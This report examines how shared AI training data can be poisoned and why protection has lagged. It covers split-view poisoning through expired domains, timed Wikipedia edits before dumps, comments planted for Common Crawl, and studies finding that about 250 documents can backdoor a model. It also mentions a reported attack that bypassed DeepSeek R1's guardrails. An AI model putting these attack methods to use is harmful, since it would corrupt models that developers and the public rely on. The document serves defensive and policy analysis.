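# Protecting shared AI training data from poisoning: who could act, and why adoption has lagged

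## How one poisoned source can reach many models, and where it could be stopped

Data poisoning means putting material into an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are especially exposed because their developers train them on more public text than anyone could read. Competing companies get much of this text from the same few sources, such as archives of web pages, public datasets and copies of Wikipedia, so harmful material in one source can reach several companies' models.

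Because many models draw on the same sources, an organisation between the open web and those models could protect all of them with one measure. The candidates are organisations that crawl the web, dataset maintainers, the platforms that store datasets, model developers, and the regulators who set rules for developers. Voluntary adoption of such measures has been slow, in good part because of where each of these actors sits on the route from a web page to a model.

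An accident suggests how one poisoned source could reach many models. In early 2025 scientists noticed the technical-sounding but meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" in published papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to AI training data. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, the phrase probably entered OpenAI's GPT-3 through Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and also appeared in the output of Claude 3.5, a model from the rival company Anthropic. The link to Common Crawl is an inference, and nobody planted the phrase, but an attacker could spread poisoned data the same way.

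### From a web page to a model

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that got most of the way from a website to a model. The page was generated by Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that some website owners set up to waste the time of AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. Nepenthes answers a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl captured one of them in early 2025, and it is now in FineWeb, a public training dataset. The page is junk rather than poison in the strict sense, but poison would follow the same route.

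A site's owner decides what its pages contain, and on many sites visitors can also add comments. Each owner controls very little of the web, but any number of models may use the same page as training data.

The next step is the crawl, in which an operator chooses which addresses to visit, saves what they return, and publishes a snapshot, a copy of a changing source at one point in time. Common Crawl does this about once a month and does not alter its raw files after writing them. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* examined 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that developers had trained at least 64 percent of them on Common Crawl. That count is three years old, and large developers also run their own crawlers, so the current share is uncertain.

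Few developers train on a raw crawl. They usually use a derived dataset, made by extracting the main text from each page, identifying its language, dropping pages that appear low-quality and removing near-duplicates. The dataset's maintainer controls each of these steps. Google made the dataset C4 this way and trained its T5 models on it, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi made RefinedWeb for its Falcon models. Each derived dataset reaches fewer models than the crawl does, but many draw heavily on the same source, Common Crawl. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open dataset, come from Common Crawl, as do all the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. A developer who switches between these datasets for safety therefore still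 relies mostly on Common Crawl.

A dataset host such as Hugging Face then stores the files and distributes them, so it controls what everyone who trains on those downloads receives. The contents of some datasets never pass through a host, because the maintainer publishes only a list of web addresses and each user downloads the material from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this allows split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes the content at an address after the dataset has listed it.

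Finally, the developer filters the data again, mixes it with other sources and trains a model. These choices protect only that developer's models and whatever others build on them. Many people may build on the same model, which is why the NSA, CISA, FBI and allied foreign agencies warn in *AI Data Security* (2025) that bad data in one model can compromise others built on it.

Most planted text would disappear somewhere along this path. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if an attacker left comments on other people's websites. They replaced real comments in saved Common Crawl pages with test text, then ran the public filters that produced Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities: that a page has comments, that text extraction keeps the planted comment, and that the page then passes the filters.

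0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The result is about 0.13 percent, which is small but nearly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067 percent). The figure rests on one set of filters, and it may be too high, since a site can have defences against automated comments that don't show up in a saved page. The formula is more useful than the result. Site owners control the first term, crawl operators and developers the second, and data curators the third. Because the terms are multiplied, anyone who halves one of them halves the total.

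The filters are designed to remove low-quality text, so they can miss well-written falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 percent of its code samples, but a public filtering procedure for code kept 93.6 percent of the samples, compared with 95.0 percent of real source code.

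### How many documents it takes

Poisoning often relies on a trigger, such as a phrase in the input, that sets off the planted behaviour. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is likely to miss the problem.

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, commonly 0.1 percent. That was reassuring, because larger models train on more text and attacking them would therefore take more poisoned text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers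 that make up a model. Each size had about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

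The attack aimed to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document contained a stretch of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how improbable each successive token is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. At the old figure of 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed around 155,000 documents of the same length.

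The number 250 may not apply to every kind of attack. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the behaviour to plant partly because they could measure it in a model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. They also planted a more serious behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, but only by poisoning fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage whose data does not usually come from a web crawl. They did not test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives the safety training that normally follows. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. Anthropic also says in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters.

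Two studies from 2026 fill in part of the gap, and they do not entirely agree. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train them as agents that issue commands on a computer. A harmful action planted in pretraining survived all the later training. In the most effective setting, the largest model carried it out at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, but this took poison amounting to 0.1 percent of the training text. In a less effective setting, success fell from 20 percent of prompts to 1.4 percent when they cut the dose to 2,500 documents, which is still ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish. These low-dose results come from single training runs.

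Graf and colleagues planted a bias without any trigger, a preference for one company over its rival, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At a dose of 0.1 percent, the largest model favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, the gap fell to 2.6 points. The bias that remained after tuning tended to be smaller in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that their attack became stronger with model size. The trigger in Hu's attack may explain the difference, since later training has little chance to correct a behaviour that stays dormant. Nobody has tested either result on models as large as those companies now sell.

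There is little evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report a later attack, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. They report that users could then get around the model's safety guardrails.

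The most useful point for protection in Anthropic's account is that an attacker can easily write a few hundred documents but will find it hard to get them into the data a developer uses. People other than the attacker control every step of that process.

### Hashes, manifests and provenance records

Several of the measures those people could take depend on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. Suppose a maintainer publishes a dataset of two text files, one of which contains only the word "hello". SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns that word into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. The maintainer lists both files and their hashes in a manifest and signs it with a secret key, which lets anyone confirm who issued it. Later, a developer downloads the files and runs an integrity check,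 which means computing the hashes again and comparing them with the manifest. If someone has changed the "h" to a capital, the new hash begins 185f8db3, and the developer knows that the file has changed. The signature matters because an attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace an unsigned manifest.

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, when someone collected it and what they did to it, none of which a hash captures. In the example, it might show that the maintainer copied the word from a particular web address on 3 March and removed the formatting. If it turns out that an attacker controlled the site that month, everyone who holds the dataset can use the record to find and remove the affected files.

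An integrity check proves that data hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash, but not that the data was harmless to begin with. The Nepenthes page in FineWeb would pass if nobody has changed it since Common Crawl saved it. A harmful Wikipedia edit that an attacker makes just before a snapshot, known as frontrunning poisoning, would also pass. Hashes do stop split-view poisoning, where the content changes after the maintainer has seen it. For text that was harmful from the start, a defender needs a way to judge content, or a provenance record good enough to support a later clean-up.

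Official guidance recommends both kinds of protection. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and its partners recommend hashes, signatures and a signed log of where data came from. They also warn users not to assume that a web-scale dataset is free of malicious content, and ask them to check for it "as much as possible" before taking the data in. For a dataset of billions of pages, that qualification allows much of the content to go unchecked.

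### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is an actor or a step that the data of many models passes through, so one measure there protects them all. Common Crawl is the obvious example, but some publishing platforms are chokepoints too. Graf and colleagues point out that a few platforms, including WordPress, run a large share of the pages that carry comments, so a stricter default on those platforms would close off many sites at once to poisoning through comments.

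An actor at a chokepoint may still be unable or unwilling to do anything useful. Four questions help sort the candidates. The first is reach, or how many models the actor's data or decisions affect. The second is control, or what the actor can change. For example, a crawl operator can publish hashes or stop visiting a site, but it cannot remove a page from a derived dataset that somebody else has made and thousands of people have copied.

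The actors who could protect the most models tend to be the least able to recognise poison. A crawl operator knows when it fetched a page and from which address, but it does not know which models developers will train on the page or how those models will behave. A developer can test a finished model for strange behaviour and trace a fault back through its own data, but if it started from someone else's dataset, it may know little about where a given document came from. This split in knowledge is one argument for provenance records that stay attached to the data.

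The last question is whether the actor has a reason to act. Banerjee and Aarne note that companies spend money to prevent outages because outages immediately lose them revenue and customers, but doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to pay for protection against tampering. A nonprofit that gives its data away has even less to gain, since a cleaner archive mostly benefits other people's models. The same four questions apply to regulators, although they don't handle the training data. A regulator can bind many developers with a single rule, but only if it has the legal power to make the rule and knows enough to require the right thing.

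## The 2023 warning to ten dataset maintainers and to Wikipedia

In 2023 a team of security researchers, Carlini and colleagues, worked out how to poison ten public image datasets, and the copies of Wikipedia that developers train on, for very little money. They reported the two flaws to the maintainers, proposed fixes and wrote some of the code themselves. Although they aimed only to report the flaws, the maintainers now knew about the problem and had a remedy available. The maintainers' response is therefore a fair measure of what a warning can achieve when protection is voluntary.

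### Buying expired domains

Developers use the ten datasets, which pair images with text, to train models that connect the two. In seven of the datasets, the text is a caption from the web page where the image appeared. In the three oldest, it is the name of the person in the picture. The maintainers publish only the text and the images' web addresses, because storing the images can take hundreds of terabytes and distributing them raises privacy and copyright problems. Users therefore download each image from its original site, perhaps years after the maintainer did.

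Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between when a maintainer lists an image's address and when someone downloads the image. If a domain's owner stops paying to renew it, anybody can register it and serve a different image at an address the dataset still lists. The attacker can't change the caption, which is stored in the maintainer's list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

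To measure how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying expired domains, the researchers looked up every domain in the datasets from two locations, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was selling it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. LAION-400M, from the German nonprofit LAION, lists 408 million images, so 0.01 percent is about 41,000. COYO-700M, from the Korean company Kakao Brain, lists 747 million.

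Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains held 6.5 percent of the images in PubFig, which dates from 2010, but only 0.3 percent of those in the English part of LAION-5B, a much larger list from 2022. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 percent of it, because Kakao Brain had spent nearly a year collecting the data and some of the domains in the earliest data had expired by then.

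An attacker may need far fewer than 41,000 images. The researchers tested this by altering their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image model on it. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 images that were hosted on cheap domains and had the word in their captions. They replaced all of these images, which made up 0.00025 percent of the dataset, with the same unrelated picture. The trained model linked that picture to the target word in 60 percent of cases. A similar attack made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe about 90 percent of the time. These rates are rough because each test used only ten pictures.

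The attack only affects people who download the dataset after an attacker has bought the domain, so the researchers also checked whether people were still downloading these datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error to every request for an image, and logged the requests for a year. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted only visitors who requested nearly all of the dataset's images on those domains and little else. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

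They found no sign that anyone had done it. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a Google dataset from 2018, they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed, but the new owner was serving advertisements. They also searched several thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, known as dumps, rather than on the live pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes these dumps. If a bad edit is present when an article is copied into a dump, it stays in that dump even after someone repairs the article. Frontrunning poisoning exploits this, so the attacker has to know when to make the edit for the dump to include it.

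In 2022 Wikimedia began a dump of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel for nearly a day, each going through its own block of articles in numerical order and at about the same speed every time. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach a given article:

time of copy ≈ start of this dump + (time of previous copy − start of previous dump)

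If the previous dump reached an article nine hours after it started, the next one would probably do the same. Wikimedia published the start times but not the time at which it copied each article, so the researchers inferred the copy times from the public edit history. Wikimedia must have copied each article after the last edit that appeared in the dump and before the first edit that was missing. Neighbouring articles in the same block narrowed the range further. Most of the predictions fell within 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by about half an hour.

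An edit fails if it is made after the page is copied, or so early that an editor reverts it first. In the researchers' data, about 32 percent of reverted edits lasted longer than an hour. They combined the timing errors with these survival times and found that at least 6.5 percent of well-timed edits would enter the English dump.

That figure is conservative about timing, since it counts any edit that might have been too late as too late, and it assumes only one attempt per article. But it leaves out the bans and rate limits that would stop someone from vandalising articles in bulk, so it is better read as the chance that a single edit succeeds than as the share of the encyclopedia an attacker could corrupt. It is also based only on past records, because the researchers thought it unethical to test the attack with real edits.

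The researchers ran the same calculation for 35 other languages, and in 22 of them an edit was more likely to succeed than in English. The median chance of success was 8.2 percent, with a range of 0.95 to 25.3 percent. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. Developers also tend to rely on them more, since other text in those languages is scarcer. Google, for example, trained the multilingual version of its BERT language model entirely on Wikipedia.

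### Who added hashes and who checks them

A user's download program can stop split-view poisoning by discarding any image that doesn't match the maintainer's hash. Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes before the warning, but their maintainers supplied no official download program, so people used scripts that others had written. The researchers examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset. Ten of the twelve did not check the hashes, and one of the other two checked them only if the user ran a separate step.

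After the warning, six of the eight remaining datasets added SHA-256 hashes, but those six came from only two publishers, LAION (four) and Google (two). Google also employed more than half of the researchers, so one of the two publishers was responding to its own staff.

 

VGG Face, a dataset of celebrity photographs, did not add the hashes. Neither did COYO-700M, which Kakao Brain had released with a looser kind of hash that does not stop a deliberate attack. Three other datasets, MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out after the researchers published their warning, and none had hashes of the content.

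The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the free download tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The option compares each image with its published SHA-256 hash.

The option is still off by default. According to the *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, version 1.47.0 computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of every image but compares it with the published hash only if the user asks. Making the comparison would therefore take little extra computation. According to the instructions, it is for anyone who wants to be "extra safe", and some of the images it drops are still good.

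Turning on hash checking for everyone is difficult because img2dataset has to know which column of a dataset holds the hashes and what type they are, and many datasets have no hashes. Still, the program does skip images by default when a website signals that it doesn't want them used for AI. Its developers have accepted losing some images for the sake of website owners, but they leave protection against poisoning to the user.

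LAION also made its hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one, according to Carlini and colleagues' reply to their paper's reviewers. The reviewers had objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers answered that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection, and that a perfect defence is of little use if people rarely apply it.

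### What strict checking costs

Google still had the original CC3M images from 2018, which allowed the researchers to measure how many would pass a check in 2023.

| CC3M images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

Applying the check reduces the share of the dataset a user keeps from 88 percent to 33 percent, a loss of 1.8 million images. An attacker with $1,000 to spend on domains could have controlled roughly 2,600 images, so the user would discard nearly 700 changed images for every one the attacker could replace. Given that loss and the lack of a known attack, it's easy to see why a developer would leave the check off.

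Nearly all of those changes are probably harmless. Websites compress, crop and resize their pictures or upload sharper versions, and any such change produces a new hash. CC3M was also five years old, and a newer dataset should lose less, though how much less is unclear. In LAION-400M the researchers counted 175 million changed images within about five months of its release, but only 8 million more over the next four months. For these counts they used a looser comparison, based on a model's numerical description of each image, and some of the early difference may come from how the images were processed.

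They needed the looser comparison because nobody had saved LAION-400M's original image files. For the same reason, the dataset's hashes must come from a later download, so if an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the replacement would pass the check.

Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, reject fewer harmlessly changed images than SHA-256 hashes do, but they are less secure. A program computes them from a picture's general appearance, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same hash or a very similar one. This tolerance also lets an attacker make small adjustments to a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. There is no known practical way to do this with SHA-256. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a new idea would be needed for a defence that is highly secure and wrongly rejects few images.

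The researchers considered a few other defenses. A maintainer could store and distribute the images directly, but this brings back the storage bills and legal problems. A developer could choose to trust a caption only when many unrelated websites pair it with the same image, which would force an attacker to control many sites. The researchers also suggested public logs, like those for web certificates, to show that every user receives the same list. These defenses help little with ordinary web pages, which often change for legitimate reasons and for which Common Crawl has no trusted reference copy.

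### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

LAION's hashes also proved useful in dealing with illegal images. On 19 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset at once, cleaned it, and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada gave LAION lists of more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION compared these and the Stanford researcher's hashes with those it had computed in early 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues. It found and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any images. If LAION had ignored the poisoning warning, it would have had no image hashes to compare and would have needed to download material that is illegal to possess.

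Along with the 2,236 links, LAION removed about 65 million other entries that its filters rated as probably unsafe. This hides the links among the other deletions, whereas a list of only the links would have been a guide to illegal images. Anyone who holds a dataset derived from the old LAION-5B can compare it with the new list and delete any entries that the new list lacks, without learning which ones were illegal.

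LAION kept the hashes and still says they ensure that no unknown image can enter a training set built from the links. That holds only if the person building the set turns the check on. The sources also differ on the type of hash. Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256, LAION mentions the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, and the example in the img2dataset instructions uses MD5.

MD5's weakness is little help to an attacker who buys an expired domain. Attackers can create two files with the same MD5 hash only if they prepare both, and the buyer would have to match an image that somebody else made, which remains impractical. However, an attacker who owned the site from the start could prepare a harmless image for LAION to record and a harmful one with the same hash to serve later.

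LAION distributes the English part of the stricter version through Hugging Face, where it had 4,269 downloads in one month in mid-2026. The page has no dataset card, which usually holds a description and instructions, so a new user would find no advice there to check the hashes. LAION also could not recall every copy of the old dataset. After the new release, a Hugging Face employee, yjernite, asked someone who had uploaded what appeared to be the original version to update or remove it (*Legal issue(s)*).

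### Wikipedia's remedies and its new dumps

Carlini and colleagues offered Wikimedia two remedies, and neither would force it to throw away good data. The first is to copy articles in random order. An attacker would then know the day of the copy but not the hour. The researchers put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If Wikimedia spread the copying evenly over 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a single edit at a random moment would be:

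1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

This assumes that the attacker doesn't use a series of accounts to put the edit back each time someone removes it.

The second remedy is to copy the articles, hold the dump for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. On the English Wikipedia, editors revert about 50 percent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the hold would cut the share of bad edits that survive in the dump from 50 percent to 10 percent. Wikimedia would have to limit corrections to trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the hold to delete good material. Neither remedy would do much about subtle falsehoods, or about articles and languages that few editors watch.

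Wikimedia is better placed to act than most organisations that supply training data to many developers. Most of them can't tell good text from bad, but Wikipedia's editors do this constantly, and a hold would give them time to finish checking. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the flaw before the paper came out.

Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its dump system, apparently without adopting either remedy. Its engineers say they did so to guarantee a level of service and to retire the old system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a page on their public task tracker. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records their decision in January 2026 to publish the new files and to cut the schedule from two dumps a month to one. This gives an attacker half as many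 opportunities, though each may be as likely to succeed as before.

The new exports still start on a fixed date, the 1st of the month. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* gives that schedule and the running times for individual Wikipedias, but it doesn't mention a random order or a holding period. In a test, the full history of the English Wikipedia took just over 26 hours to export, so one more day would be a small addition to a monthly release.

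The new system's method of collecting text may also have changed the attack. It draws on a database that Wikimedia updates from a stream of page edits, instead of visiting the articles one by one. If each export captures the database at a single moment, an attacker would no longer need to estimate a separate time for each article. The 2022 success rates may be too low or too high for this system.

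Wikimedia did improve its integrity checks. Each new export comes with a list of SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, where an engineer proposed them as a replacement for MD5 and SHA-1. Users can now confirm that nobody has altered the files since Wikimedia exported them, but the hashes don't prevent frontrunning.

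Some users will stay on the old system in any case. Wikimedia has deprecated the old files that contain every page or every past revision, but it has no plan to withdraw the old file of current articles. People who want only Wikipedia's text commonly use that file.

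## Common Crawl

Wikipedia's editors read at least some of what goes into its dumps, but nobody reads the pages in Common Crawl's archive before the foundation releases them, and there are far too many. The October 2026 crawl alone contains 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*.

### The foundation and its money

Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur who sold an earlier company to Google in 2003, founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers web data that they couldn't afford to collect themselves. He still chairs the board. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, his family's foundation is the main funder, and about 18 people work at Common Crawl. The board had three members in 2025, according to the *Our Team* page, and one of them also ran the family foundation's finances and operations.

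Common Crawl's budget is tiny compared with those of the companies that use its data. It had revenue of $1.5 million and expenses of $1.3 million in 2024, according to tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*. Grantable also lists a $500,000 grant from the Elbaz foundation that year. Amazon hosts the archive under a sponsorship programme, and users download it for free.

Common Crawl and its critics disagree about how much the foundation depends on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Rich Skrenta, the executive director, calls such gifts a small fraction of the foundation's operating needs, but these two made up more than a third of its 2023 revenue of about $1.3 million. Skrenta may be counting donated hosting among those needs, since he has put the running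 costs at "millions of dollars". The News Media Alliance, an American publishers' group, attributes over 60 percent of donations in 2024 to donors with ties to AI companies or data brokers in its letter *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), though the group is in a dispute with Common Crawl and defines that category broadly. Skrenta says no donor controls what the foundation collects, publishes or removes.

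### From a crawl to a dataset

The foundation's crawler, CCBot, prioritises sites near the centre of the web's network of links. In August 2026 it fetched 2.14 billion pages from about 40 million hosts in two weeks, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). It had never visited about a third of the addresses before.

Each crawl comes in three formats. WARC files hold the server's full response, along with details of the request and the crawl. WAT files hold only metadata, such as links, and WET files hold only plain text. The August WARC files take up about 85 tebibytes compressed, and the WET files about 6. Someone with little storage can work from the WET files, but has to accept the foundation's choices about which text to extract.

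Google made C4 in 2019 by filtering a single crawl, so a page that someone poisons today cannot get into it. Hugging Face released FineWeb in 2024 and has kept adding to it, so it contains the Nepenthes page that Common Crawl captured in 2025. Adding new crawls keeps a dataset useful for longer but also exposes it to newly poisoned pages.

The filters behind Dolma 3, which Graf and colleagues describe in detail, illustrate what such a maintainer does. The first rules drop pages that come from blocked addresses, have an unsuitable length, or contain too many symbols or repeated passages. The next step keeps a page only if a classifier gives it at least a 65 percent chance of being English and it contains at least two very common English words. Finally, another classifier scores the page's quality, and the page must beat a threshold that depends on its topic. None of these steps checks who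 wrote the text.

### How many current models use it

Mozilla's figure of 64 percent covers models published up to 2023, and nobody has produced a comparable count since. The evidence is best for models whose developers publish their training data. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models on Dolma 3, a dataset in which almost all the documents come from Common Crawl.

Public information on how much large commercial models rely on Common Crawl is limited. Common Crawl says that more than 80 percent of GPT-3's training tokens came from its data, whereas the New York Times put the share at 60 percent when it sued OpenAI (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Both figures may be right, because OpenAI drew more heavily on some sources than on others, so Common Crawl's share of the text collected differs from its share of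 the text used in training. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these figures may not hold for current models. A 2025 article in The Atlantic, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as users of the archive, but this doesn't show how much of any current model's training data came from it. Nvidia also gives other developers a tool for downloading whole crawls, which suggests that demand continues.

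Large developers also have their own crawlers. beSpacific's *Who blocks OpenAI, Google AI and Common Crawl?* reports that OpenAI and Google were already crawling the web systematically in the days of Google's Bard chatbot. The two companies don't publish how much of their data comes from their own crawls and how much from Common Crawl, and Graf and colleagues warn that the companies' crawlers may differ in scope, frequency and filtering. A measure at Common Crawl would therefore protect most of the data behind open models but an unknown share of the data behind commercial ones. A poisoned page on the open web, however, is available to every crawler that visits it.

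### No trusted copy of the web

Because no trusted copy of the web exists, a page that an attacker poisons before CCBot crawls it will pass every later integrity check, as the Nepenthes page would. Older crawls are a poor substitute for a trusted copy because they lack many pages, and legitimate pages also change between crawls.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, identifies itself by name, so a malicious site can also recognise it and send it text that nobody else sees. Common Crawl could catch some of this by fetching a sample of pages again under another name, but it has long promised publishers that it identifies itself openly.

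The foundation has also chosen not to clean the archive much. In an early blog post, Common Crawl explained that people who build spam filters need a crawl with spam in it, and that it lacked the resources to check the accuracy of any filter it developed. Both reasons apply to poisoned pages too, since researchers need examples to study and any page Common Crawl removed by mistake would be missing for every user.

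### What happened to planted comments

An attacker can also get text into the archive without controlling any website, by posting comments. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13 percent of such attempts would reach a dataset. To reach that figure, they scanned 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl for the code of known comment systems and planted comments in the saved pages. The planted comments were short question-and-answer pairs averaging about 38 words. The team also posted comments on private copies of WordPress to confirm that a real comment would show up in a crawl.

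On pages that had comments, most of the loss came in the filters. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 28.8 percent passed the first rules, 40.4 percent of those passed the language filter, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed the quality filter:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

With the original comments left in place, 7.2 percent of pages passed the filters, which the researchers did not consider a significant difference. Filtering evidently depends on the page as a whole, and a comment at the bottom has little effect. An attacker can also easily avoid some of the loss by using only English pages, since the language filter mainly removes pages in other languages.

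The overall result of 0.13 percent is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments. On a page with comments, a comment's chance of surviving both extraction and filtering is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset, the number that was enough to plant gibberish in the experiments by Souly's team, would need to post about 6,300 comments and look through roughly 186,000 pages to find places for them. Only about 23 percent of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account, so an attacker who didn't want to register anywhere would have to look through some 820,000 pages, which automated tools can do. These numbers assume that the comments stay up until CCBot's next visit.

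A comment that survives the filters may still not change a model. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gibberish survived in only 1.2 percent of documents and the trigger for an attack on safety training in 6.7 percent, but plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 percent.

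But later training largely undid the effect of plain claims. With poison at 0.001 percent of the training text, the largest model favoured the attacker's company 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and instruction tuning cut this to 2.3 points. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels, which makes the comments look more natural, the poison had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning, even at 0.1 percent. In these fairly small models, the text most likely to pass through curation was also the easiest to train away. A trigger made of ordinary words might both pass curation and survive later training, but the researchers didn't test one.

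Graf and colleagues also ruled out adverts, which likewise let outsiders put text on other people's pages. Most adverts load only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, and CCBot saves pages without running it. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text adverts.

### The dispute over removals

In November 2025, a copyright dispute raised public questions about whether Common Crawl can remove bad pages from its archive. Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that AI companies were getting paywalled news articles through the archive and that the foundation appeared to be lying to publishers about it. The New York Times and a Danish rights group had asked the foundation to remove their articles, but Reisner found them still in the archive.

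The foundation's public search tool made this hard for publishers to discover. It showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Reisner found the same fault for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded its articles were gone.

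In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied lying to anyone. He explained that the foundation cannot edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public tools and indexes. He wrote that a "no captures" result reflects how the foundation builds the index, and that nobody had claimed removal was instant or complete. He also denied that CCBot goes behind paywalls.

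Both sides agree that the old pages stayed in the files, but they dispute what the foundation led publishers to believe. The search tool is evidence against the foundation, since a publisher would naturally read "no captures" as meaning that there were none. News Media Alliance says some members asked for removals more than two and a half years ago without success, and notes that the foundation's own terms of use reserve the right to remove any content at any time. Another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026. Tobitt reports that its lawyers allege Common Crawl sometimes confirmed that it was complying and much later cited the cost of overcoming technical problems. Skrenta declined to comment on that letter.

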